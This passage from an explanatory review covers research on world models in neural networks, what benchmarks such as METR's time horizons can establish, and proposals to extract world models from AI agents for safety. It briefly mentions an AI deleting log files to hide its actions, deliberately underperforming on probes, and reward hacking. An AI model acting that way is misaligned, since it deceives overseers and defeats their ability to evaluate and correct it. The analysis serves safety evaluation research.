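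Grimm argues that agents with limited capacity should use it for models of this kind, and sees the principle behind several successful systems, including the game-playing program MuZero. *Proper Value Equivalence (2021)* points out that conventional methods, which ignore how the agent will use its model, may put effort into irrelevant parts of the environment. The drawback of a value-equivalent model appears when the task changes, as in the example with state B.

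### Taxi routes

Language models learn by predicting the next token, a word or other symbol, so it matters how much structure accurate prediction forces them to have. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied worlds with finitely many states, in which each token is either invalid or leads to one definite next state. They proved that if a model allows exactly the valid next tokens after every valid sequence, it also generates exactly the valid sequences, and so recovers the world in their sense.

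The theorem has almost no tolerance for error, as a modified game of Connect-4 shows. Players drop discs into seven columns until all the columns are full. A model that always gives each column a probability of one seventh contains no information about the board. Yet with 1,000 rows, its next move is certain to be legal in more than 99% of positions, because a move is illegal only when its column is full. Positions that allow the same next moves may differ only in what they allow hundreds of moves later.

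The main experiment used the pickup and drop-off points of taxi rides in Manhattan. Each ride became a sequence with an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions, on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One network trained on shortest routes, another on shortest routes after random changes to the street lengths, and a third on random walks. The networks had 89 million or 1.5 billion parameters. The one trained on shortest routes found the true shortest path for 97% of new origin-destination pairs.

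Vafa and colleagues then applied two tests that cover more than the next turn. The compression test takes two routes that have the same destination and have reached the same intersection, and checks whether the network allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes routes that have reached different states and checks whether the network allows the continuations that distinguish them. In a final experiment, they randomly replaced some of the network's turns with other legal turns, as a road closure might.

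| Training routes | Next turn legal | Intersection decoded from activity | Compression score | Distinction recall | Valid routes with 1% detours | Valid routes with 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.08 |
| Shortest, with altered lengths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

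The values of 1.00 for legal turns are rounded, and no network was perfect. Vafa and colleagues also rebuilt the street map implied by the random-walk network's routes. It contained streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. They then added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate and rebuilt the map from those. This map was much closer to the real one, so the network's errors were not just random.

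The compression score is strict. Two routes to the same state score 0 if the test finds even one continuation that the network accepts after the first route and rejects after the second, and 1 otherwise. A small change in a probability near the acceptance threshold of 0.01 is enough to cause a failure. The random-walk network scored 0.50 but still produced valid routes 74% of the time when random detours replaced three turns in four. A low compression score therefore shows that a network treats the same place inconsistently, but not how much the inconsistency matters. The detour test gives a better idea of the practical loss, which was severe for the other two networks.

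The routes that a network trains on also determine what structure its training loss can force. The training set of shortest routes had 120 million tokens, or about six for each of the roughly 21 million combinations of intersection and destination, while the set of random walks had about 220 for each. Shortest routes also rarely visit the places where a detour would leave the driver. The pattern was the same in the board game Othello. A network trained on randomly generated games passed both tests and one trained on championship games did poorly, although the two had similar scores on the older tests.

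### Planetary orbits

A network can also predict orbits accurately without having the expected structure. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, totaling 20 billion tokens. The network predicted planets' positions in new systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect prediction.

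They then tested what the network would infer from a little new data. They trained it further to output the gravitational force on each planet, using 1% of the true forces in our solar system, and it predicted the other forces poorly. To identify the law it was following, they also trained it on the sizes of forces in simulated systems and searched for a formula that fitted its answers. Five samples of systems gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's. Three left out the distance between the planet and its star, and each of the five contained only one of the two masses. When they used a simple comparison model that received the true positions, velocities and masses, the same search found Newton's law every time.

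A planet's mass hardly affects its orbit around a much heavier star, so a network could not have learned that mass from the positions. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two observed forces from each test system in the training data, so missing masses cannot fully explain the failure.

The high R² is weaker evidence of physical knowledge than it seems. With weekly observations, a predictor that ignores gravity and extends a straight line through a planet's last two positions has an R² of about 0.9998 for a circular orbit like the Earth's. For one like Jupiter's, its R² falls short of 1 by only about one part in 100 million. Half of the simulated systems used weekly intervals. The other half used six-month intervals, where a straight line can fail badly, but fitting an ellipse to the past positions would be enough for a high R².

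Vafa and colleagues found evidence that an Othello network similarly kept only as much of the board as it needed for the next move. After the network had learned to predict legal moves, they trained it to output the whole board instead. Its boards often contained errors, but the wrong boards frequently allowed the same legal moves as the true ones.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment with changes and got a different result. They attribute part of the original failure to how positions were encoded. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, and at the start of training it had no information about which tokens stood for nearby positions. In the released network, the best linear fit from the token embeddings to the coordinates had an R² of only 0.86. A network needs accurate positions to work out distances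 and forces.

Liu and colleagues instead supplied the coordinates as continuous numbers and added noise to the past positions during training. When the network could see 100 past positions, its activity encoded the shape of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998 and the force with an R² of about 0.9. When it could see only two, R² was about 0.9 for the ellipse and 0.999 for the force. The networks that saw more positions also predicted better, so choosing the network with the lowest prediction error would select one that encodes the ellipse more precisely than the force. The network encoded the force precisely only when a separate limit on memory prevented it from fitting a curve. Similarly, a tolerance on the error forced a controller to contain a slow integrator only when its gain was limited.

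Every system in the experiment had the same gravitational strength, so the force depended only on the planet's position. The result shows that the network computed force from position, but not that it had found a law relating force to different masses. Another limit is that Liu and colleagues had to know which quantities to look for.

### Belief states

Other researchers have found internal structure that predicting the next token alone would not require. They generate data from hidden Markov models, in which an unseen state changes at random and emits symbols. The best predictor keeps a belief state, the probabilities of the hidden states given the symbols so far. *Transformers learn factored representations (2026)* explains that this belief state is enough to calculate the probability of any future sequence.

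*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a process that repeats 0, 1 and a random digit. For an observer who starts at an unknown point, the next digit after 01 must be the random one, while after 10 it is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. Both histories give the next digit a 50% chance of being 0, so a predictor scored only on that digit need not distinguish them. But if the next digit is 0, the digit after it is certain to be 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. A predictor that reads each digit once and keeps only a summary must remember the difference to predict that later digit. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, can reread its context, so this argument does not show that it must store a belief state.

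Shai and colleagues nevertheless found belief states in small transformers. For a process with three hidden states, the set of possible beliefs forms a fractal, and a flat projection of the network's activity reproduced it. They also studied a process with 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next symbol. Distances between the network's internal representations matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95) much better than distances between next-symbol predictions (R² = 0.31). This was true when they combined all the network's layers, but not in the last layer alone, where distinctions that do not affect the next symbol are no longer useful.

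Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) extended the finding to larger language models in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*. They gave six open models sequences of 20,000 symbols from 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them newly designed. Linear readings of the models' activity recovered the belief states with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. Replacing the internal code for one belief with the code for another moved the predictions towards those implied by the new belief. Inserting a random belief did not move them towards that target.

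The models' predictions were weaker than their internal codes. The larger models most often predicted about as well as a method that uses only the last three to five symbols. Linear readings can also find apparent structure too easily, since for most families of process they recovered much of the belief state even when each symbol in a sequence was independent of the rest. Balcells and colleagues compared their results with such cases and found extra information in most processes, but not all. They leave open whether this extra information affects predictions beyond the next symbol.

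These results are compatible with the taxi and orbit experiments because the two sets of studies measure different things. The belief-state studies test whether a network's activity contains information, mostly for processes with few hidden states and on the kinds of sequences the network predicts well. Vafa and colleagues test whether a network behaves consistently in unusual situations or on new tasks. In the taxi experiment, networks that failed the behavioural tests still contained enough information for a linear reading to recover the current intersection more than 90% of the time. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes (2026)* notes that the theory of optimal prediction does not predict how a network will treat sequences it has never seen, and suggests that the network's architecture may explain successful generalisation.

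Broader training may narrow the gap. *Beliefs in feedback (2026)* describes experiments in which transformers trained on constrained random walks first computed a summary of the state and then the predictions, using the same summary for several variants of the task. The taxi network that handled detours was also trained on random walks.

The table compares the measures, with a tolerance of 1% where one applies.

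| Measure | Structure that a good score forces | Exception that it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Regret on every task | Knowledge of every transition that matters much to at least one task | Small errors everywhere |
| Average regret | Knowledge of transitions that matter to many tasks | Total failure on 1% of the test |
| Additive regret | Knowledge relevant to goals that are reasonably achievable | Ignoring a goal whose best success rate is 0.001 |
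| Proportional regret | Knowledge relevant to unlikely goals as well | Falling short by 1% of the best success rate |
| Rewards with a discount factor of 0.9 | Knowledge of what happens in the first 44 steps | Ignoring everything later |
| Accuracy | Which outcome is likelier | Any error in the probability that leaves the same outcome likelier |
| Logarithmic score | Approximate probabilities | Large relative errors for rare events |
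| Success in one environment | Patterns that hold in that environment | Reliance on coincidences |
| Many goals in one environment | Transition probabilities | Ignorance of which of two simultaneous changes caused the other |
| One task in many changed environments | Causes of the variables that affect the reward | Missing weak influences and irrelevant variables |
| Planning for fixed rewards | At most a model that predicts values correctly | Wrong transitions with the right average value |
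| Legal next token | Which tokens are legal now | Confusing states that differ only in what they allow later |

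## What these theorems could establish about frontier AI models

Evaluators usually report how often a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, completes the tasks in a set. That success rate alone does not satisfy the conditions of any theorem about agents. Richens and colleagues' result recovers transition probabilities from an agent that achieves many goals. The table lists what an evaluator would have to establish before applying it.

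| Condition | What an evaluator would need | Position for frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| A known gap to the best possible performance | The highest achievable success rate on each goal | Benchmarks report success rates alone |
| Low regret on the probe goals | Results on goals that repeat one transition many times | Benchmarks consist of other tasks |
| Fixed transition probabilities | Evidence that each action keeps the same odds throughout the test | Plausible in a sealed test system, false on the open web |
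| A way back to every state | A means for the model to undo each step | Holds if the model has a reset command |
| Finitely many states | A list of the states | Short for simple games, astronomically long for a computer |
| A full view of the state | A check of what the model can see | The view is usually partial |
| One consistent policy | The same choice when the wording of a goal changes | Depends on the prompt and the supporting software |

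### From success rates to regret

Suppose a model achieves a goal in half of its runs. Its failure rate δ is 0.5 if the best possible agent always succeeds, 0.17 if the best possible agent succeeds 60% of the time, and zero if the best possible agent also succeeds only half the time.

This ceiling can determine whether a theorem gives any guarantee. Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so the relevant guarantee is the one Cifuentes proved for agents that randomise, which requires a failure rate below 0.5. It doesn't cover the model in the example if the ceiling is 100%, but if the ceiling is 60%, probe goals of 50 attempts each would determine a transition probability of 0.5 to within 0.13.

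Evaluators rarely know the ceiling. They could calculate it from the environment's transition probabilities, but then they would already have the model they wanted to extract. A comparison with skilled people gives only a lower limit on the failure rate. If the best human team succeeds 60% of the time, the ceiling is at least 60%, so the failure rate is at least 0.17. The theorems need an upper limit, and without further knowledge the only safe one comes from assuming a ceiling of 100%.

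Broken tasks cause the opposite error. The best-known data of this kind comes from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do. In a January note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) warned that broken or unfair tasks could cap scores at 98%. A model that scores 97% would then appear to have a failure rate of 0.03, when its true rate is about 0.01.

How the failures are spread across tasks also matters. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes GPT-5's results on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A model can therefore have an average success rate near one half and a worst-case failure rate of 1, provided the tasks it always fails are solvable.

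Even when a model "always" succeeds at a task, the evidence is weak, because METR runs each task only six times. Six successes out of six are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true success rate as low as 61%. Showing a success rate of at least 99% at the same confidence level takes 299 runs without a failure. METR similarly estimates that measuring performance at 99% reliability would take about 300 highly diverse tasks for each range of task lengths. A worst-case theorem is more demanding, since the evaluator would need hundreds of runs for every probe goal.

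### What a time horizon measures

METR summarises a model's results as a time horizon, the task length at which it estimates the model has a 50% chance of success. To find this, METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task and fits a curve relating that time to the model's chance of success. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a time horizon of at least 16 hours, and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure.

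Estimates of a single model's horizon are imprecise even below 16 hours. In its January note, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. When METR enlarged its set of tasks the same month, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and one GPT-4 version's fell by 57% (METR, 2026). In March, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for noise in the task lengths could lower the 50% horizons of frontier models by about 30%, but it could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

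The growth trend is more secure than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler's forum post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

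Better measurements would still leave a mismatch of units, because a horizon is measured in hours of human work and the depth in the theorem is a number of sub-goals. Human time also tracks difficulty for AI systems unevenly. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Progress from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

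METR also excludes the kind of length that the theorem relies on. It counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because it doesn't count a task as long if it splits into independent pieces. A probe goal requires the agent to take the same action in the same state dozens of times, so by METR's standard it would be a short task repeated many times. A long horizon is therefore not evidence of competence at deep probe goals, and a model with a short horizon might be very good at them.

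The range of tasks is another difficulty. METR's are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and its January note reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use. A regret bound that covered all these fields would have to reflect the field where models perform worst. METR's November update includes more open-ended work. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that models manage much shorter tasks in real research than the benchmarks imply.

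These results are evidence against assuming that a benchmark score carries over to the theorem's goals. They are weaker evidence against the theorem, because success at a probe goal is easy to check automatically, and models do best on such tasks.

### Environments that stay the same

Suppose a model books flights on a website. Pressing the confirm button completes a booking with probability 0.9 until the owners redesign the page, and with probability 0.5 afterwards. If the redesign comes halfway through 100 attempts, an agent that anticipated it would expect about 70 successes, and the evaluator would recover a probability of 0.7, which is wrong for both versions of the page. The probe goals also require the agent to return to the same state for every attempt, but a model cannot unsend an email and may be unable to restore a deleted file.

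An evaluator can avoid both problems by putting the model in a sealed copy of the system and giving it a reset command, but the number of states would still be a problem. Twenty on/off settings already produce about a million states, and a file of 1,000 bits has about 10³⁰¹ possible contents. The evaluator would have to group states into coarser ones, such as "logged in" and "not logged in". The odds of each outcome of an action may then depend on details that the grouping leaves out, so they would no longer be fixed.

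The agent's view is also limited. In *How do World Models and Policies Compose in LLM Agents?* (2026), for example, a language model receives the current observation and a limited number of earlier turns. *What Capable Agents Must Know* explains that an evaluator then can't infer a single transition probability from the agent's choice, and can test only how accurately the agent predicts observations.

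### The cost of extracting everything

*What Capable Agents Must Know* puts the number of probe goals in the original proof at the order of n|A||S|², where n is the goal depth, |A| the number of actions and |S| the number of states. A million states, 100 actions and a depth of 100 give

100 × 100 × (10⁶)² = 10¹⁶ goals.

At 1,000 questions a second, this would take about 317,000 years. A depth of 100 allows 49 attempts per goal, so a binary search could find the switching point for each transition in six questions. That would reduce the total to 6 × 10¹⁴ questions, or 19,000 years. If each action led to at most ten states and the evaluator knew which ones, only a billion transitions would remain and testing them would take 70 days, but the evaluator would already have a large part of a world model.

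These figures cover only the agent's opening choices. To confirm that it also carries them out, the evaluator has to let it pursue the goals, and measuring one success rate to within five percentage points takes about 400 runs.

The result would also be coarse. For an optimal agent, 49 attempts determine each probability to within about 0.02. That precision is useful for a button that works 90% of the time, but useless when an action leads to one of a million equally likely states, since each probability is then 0.000001.

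In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the same search takes only 12,000 questions.

### Sampling and chosen transitions

An evaluator who only wants to know how accurate the model is on average doesn't need to extract the whole table. The average-regret theorem in *What Capable Agents Must Know* uses the agent's average regret over a set of probes, and a random sample estimates this equally well however large the set is. With 10,000 sampled goals, the standard error is at most 0.005.

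With a million states, though, an agent that bet against every transition would have an average regret of only about one in a million, and an evaluator who sampled 10,000 goals could not distinguish it from a competent agent. The evaluator would have to draw the probes from transitions that occur in practice, and the conclusion would then apply to those.

Lu and colleagues go further by certifying transitions one by one. They point out that success in realistic web tasks often depends on a single step, such as logging in, selecting the right version of an item or submitting a checkout form. For each transition, their algorithm uses one question per possible number of successes, so with 100 attempts per goal, 1,000 chosen transitions require 100,000 questions. The algorithm also needs the true probability of each transition. For a checkout form that works 90% of the time, 1,000 recorded submissions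 would be enough to estimate that probability to within about 0.02.

Lu and colleagues call the outcome a scoped audit, which holds only for transitions that someone can verify in a trusted test environment. They suggest that developers could also train towards it by concentrating on likely bottlenecks and gradually enlarging the certified set. This seems the most practical of the proposals, but someone has to choose the transitions in advance, and accidents often begin with steps that nobody thought to list. For example, a certificate for the login page and the checkout form gives no information about what the model expects when a payment fails halfway.

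### Experiments with language-model agents

There is reason to expect language models to learn how actions change their surroundings. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) observes that a model trained on records of interaction learns to predict both the next action and its result, so the same training teaches it a policy and a world model. It adds that a model can predict plausible sequences without accurately predicting what a given action will do. The taxi experiments are an example of this.

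*Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) tested a language model's knowledge of environments more directly by having it write out explicit models of small environments that an agent can only partly see. A single request produced an exact model for several of these environments, while others needed repeated refinement.

In an environment called Four rooms, however, agents that planned with exact models from a single request achieved a return of only 0.049, against a best possible 0.639, which is a relative shortfall of 0.92. The paper attributes this to belief tracking and a limited planning budget. An evaluator who looked only at performance would have found almost no evidence of a world model, although the agents had perfect ones.

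In a further test, the language model received only anonymised sequences of actions and observations. In an environment with stacked blocks, it inferred that some of the numbers described a stack and a held object. In grid worlds it identified the walls and floor correctly, but tended to treat the marker of the agent's position as part of the scenery. That error would matter for any probe goal, because all of them concern the results of the agent's own actions.

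*Learning POMDP World Models* extracts the model from what the system writes, whereas the theorems infer it from the system's choices. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) compares two ways of using a language model's knowledge. In one, the language model translates a verbal description of an environment into an explicit set of transitions, and a simple learning program uses them to find a good policy by trial and error. In the other, language-model agents act in the same environment turn by turn. The researchers caution that the comparison does not establish a general advantage for agents with explicit world models or prove an inherent limit of sequence models. Because it measures performance, it also leaves open how much of the environment a language model's own choices encode.

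A third approach is to train for a world model deliberately. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) rewards a language model first for predicting the next state after each action, and only later for completing tasks. The reward depends on whether the prediction matches the real outcome in meaning, not wording. According to the paper, the resulting knowledge can improve the model's decisions. This supports the claim that a better world model improves performance, which is the converse of a necessity theorem.

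None of these three studies gives an agent the theorem's either-or goals. A direct test would take little compute in an environment with 20 states. The evaluator could let a language model explore, recover a transition table from its answers to the 12,000 questions, and then ask it for each transition probability. If only the stated probabilities were accurate, the model would know the environment without using that knowledge in its choices. If only the recovered ones were accurate, its choices would contain information it cannot report.

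### What a successful application would show

If every condition in the table held, the evaluator could conclude that the tested environment's transition probabilities can be recovered from the system's choices, to within a stated error.

However, the conclusion applies to the whole system. METR's evaluations combine a model with software that gives it tools and manages its steps, as do most practical agents. If the software can consult documentation or run a simulator before the opening choice, the information may come from there instead of the network. The theorem does not show where the information is, or that the system uses it to plan.

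The procedure from Richens and colleagues also gives no information about the system's aims, because the evaluator has to supply the goals. It starts from a policy and a goal and finds the world model. Richens and colleagues compare this with two older problems: planning, which starts from a world model and a goal and finds a policy, and inverse reinforcement learning, which starts from a policy and a world model and finds the goal.

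Someone who sees only a model's behaviour in ordinary use knows neither its goal nor its world model, and many combinations of the two could explain what they see. A person who carries an umbrella may think rain is likely and mind it a little, or think it unlikely and mind it a lot. Richens and colleagues note that even an observer who knows the world model can fully determine the goal only by seeing optimal behaviour in several environments. For example, a model that accurately predicts the effect of deleting a log file could use that knowledge to free disk space or to hide what it has done.

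A failed application establishes even less. A system may do badly on the probes because it lacks the information, plans poorly, misunderstands the question or deliberately underperforms.

### The case for extraction as a safety tool

Richens and colleagues argue that their theorem could make AI systems safer. Several AI safety proposals depend on an accurate predictive model of the agent and its surroundings, for example to check a plan before the agent carries it out. But AI systems may become competent in domains that people cannot yet model. The theorem could offer a way around this, because it guarantees that an evaluator can extract a model from a competent system. The model also becomes more accurate as the system gets better at long tasks, where Richens and colleagues expect problems such as reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in how a task is scored. They leave developing scalable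 extraction methods to future work.

The argument is sound but limited, because long plans require a more accurate model than testing at the same depth provides. If a plan has 100 steps that each succeed with probability 0.99, its overall chance of success is 37%. An extracted model that estimated each step's probability at 0.98, which is within the error that 100 attempts guarantee for an optimal agent, would predict 13%.

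The problem is worse for rare disasters. A fault with probability 0.001 per step has a 63% chance of occurring at least once in 1,000 steps, but the theorem does not guarantee that a near-optimal agent represents transitions that rare. The extracted model could omit the fault, and a plan checked against it could then wrongly appear safe.

### Predicting an agent outside its tested range

Bellot, Richens and Everitt, three of the four researchers behind the theorem, also studied which decisions an evaluator can rule out when an AI system enters a new environment (*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, 2025). Their assumptions strongly favour the evaluator: the system has a world model, its beliefs about the results of its decisions are correct in the environment where it has been observed, and it always chooses what it believes to be best.

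Their example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments A and B. In the original population, 40% of patients have good blood pressure. Treatment A works for all of them and treatment B for half. Among the other 60%, each treatment works for a third. The system therefore prefers A. Now suppose all patients also take a second drug, which gives everyone good blood pressure.

The data do not show how the 60% would respond to either treatment once their blood pressure had changed. Treatment A could work for 40% to 100% of all patients, and B for 20% to 80%. The system may believe that A is better by as much as 80 percentage points or worse by as much as 40. Both beliefs fit everything it has done so far, so the evaluator cannot predict its choice. A transition model extracted only from the original population has the same limitation.

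The evaluator can predict the system's decision when the new conditions were already common. If the success rates within each group were the same but more than two thirds of the original patients had good blood pressure, A would have to be better after the change, and the evaluator could rule out B. Observing the system in several environments also narrows the possibilities. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if the evaluator and the system know that something about blood pressure will change but not what, no record of past behaviour can rule out any decision.

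They also cover imperfect systems. If the system's beliefs can differ from the true probabilities by up to 0.1 in total variation, a standard measure of the distance between two distributions, they estimate that the lowest possible advantage of A falls from −0.4 to −0.55. This estimate comes from random sampling, which can miss the extreme case. A direct calculation that allows an error of 0.1 for each treatment gives −0.6. If the system reliably prefers a treatment only when it seems better by more than 0.1, the evaluator can rule out B only when more than 73% of patients have good blood pressure.

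The system might also pursue a goal slightly different from the one the evaluator measures. If at least 90% of the outcomes that are good by the evaluator's measure are also good by the system's own criterion, the lower limit on A's advantage is −0.64. If nothing is known about how the two goals are related, the limit is −1, the lowest value possible, and past behaviour gives no guidance.

Some of a system's beliefs can't be inferred from its behaviour, even when its environment stays the same. One common definition calls a decision fair to a person if its expected result would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. Bellot and colleagues show that any record of a system's decisions is consistent with the system believing that the person's group makes no difference to the expected result, and also with it believing that the group makes a large difference. An observer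 therefore can't prove from the record that the system considers its own decisions unfair, or that it considers them close to fair.
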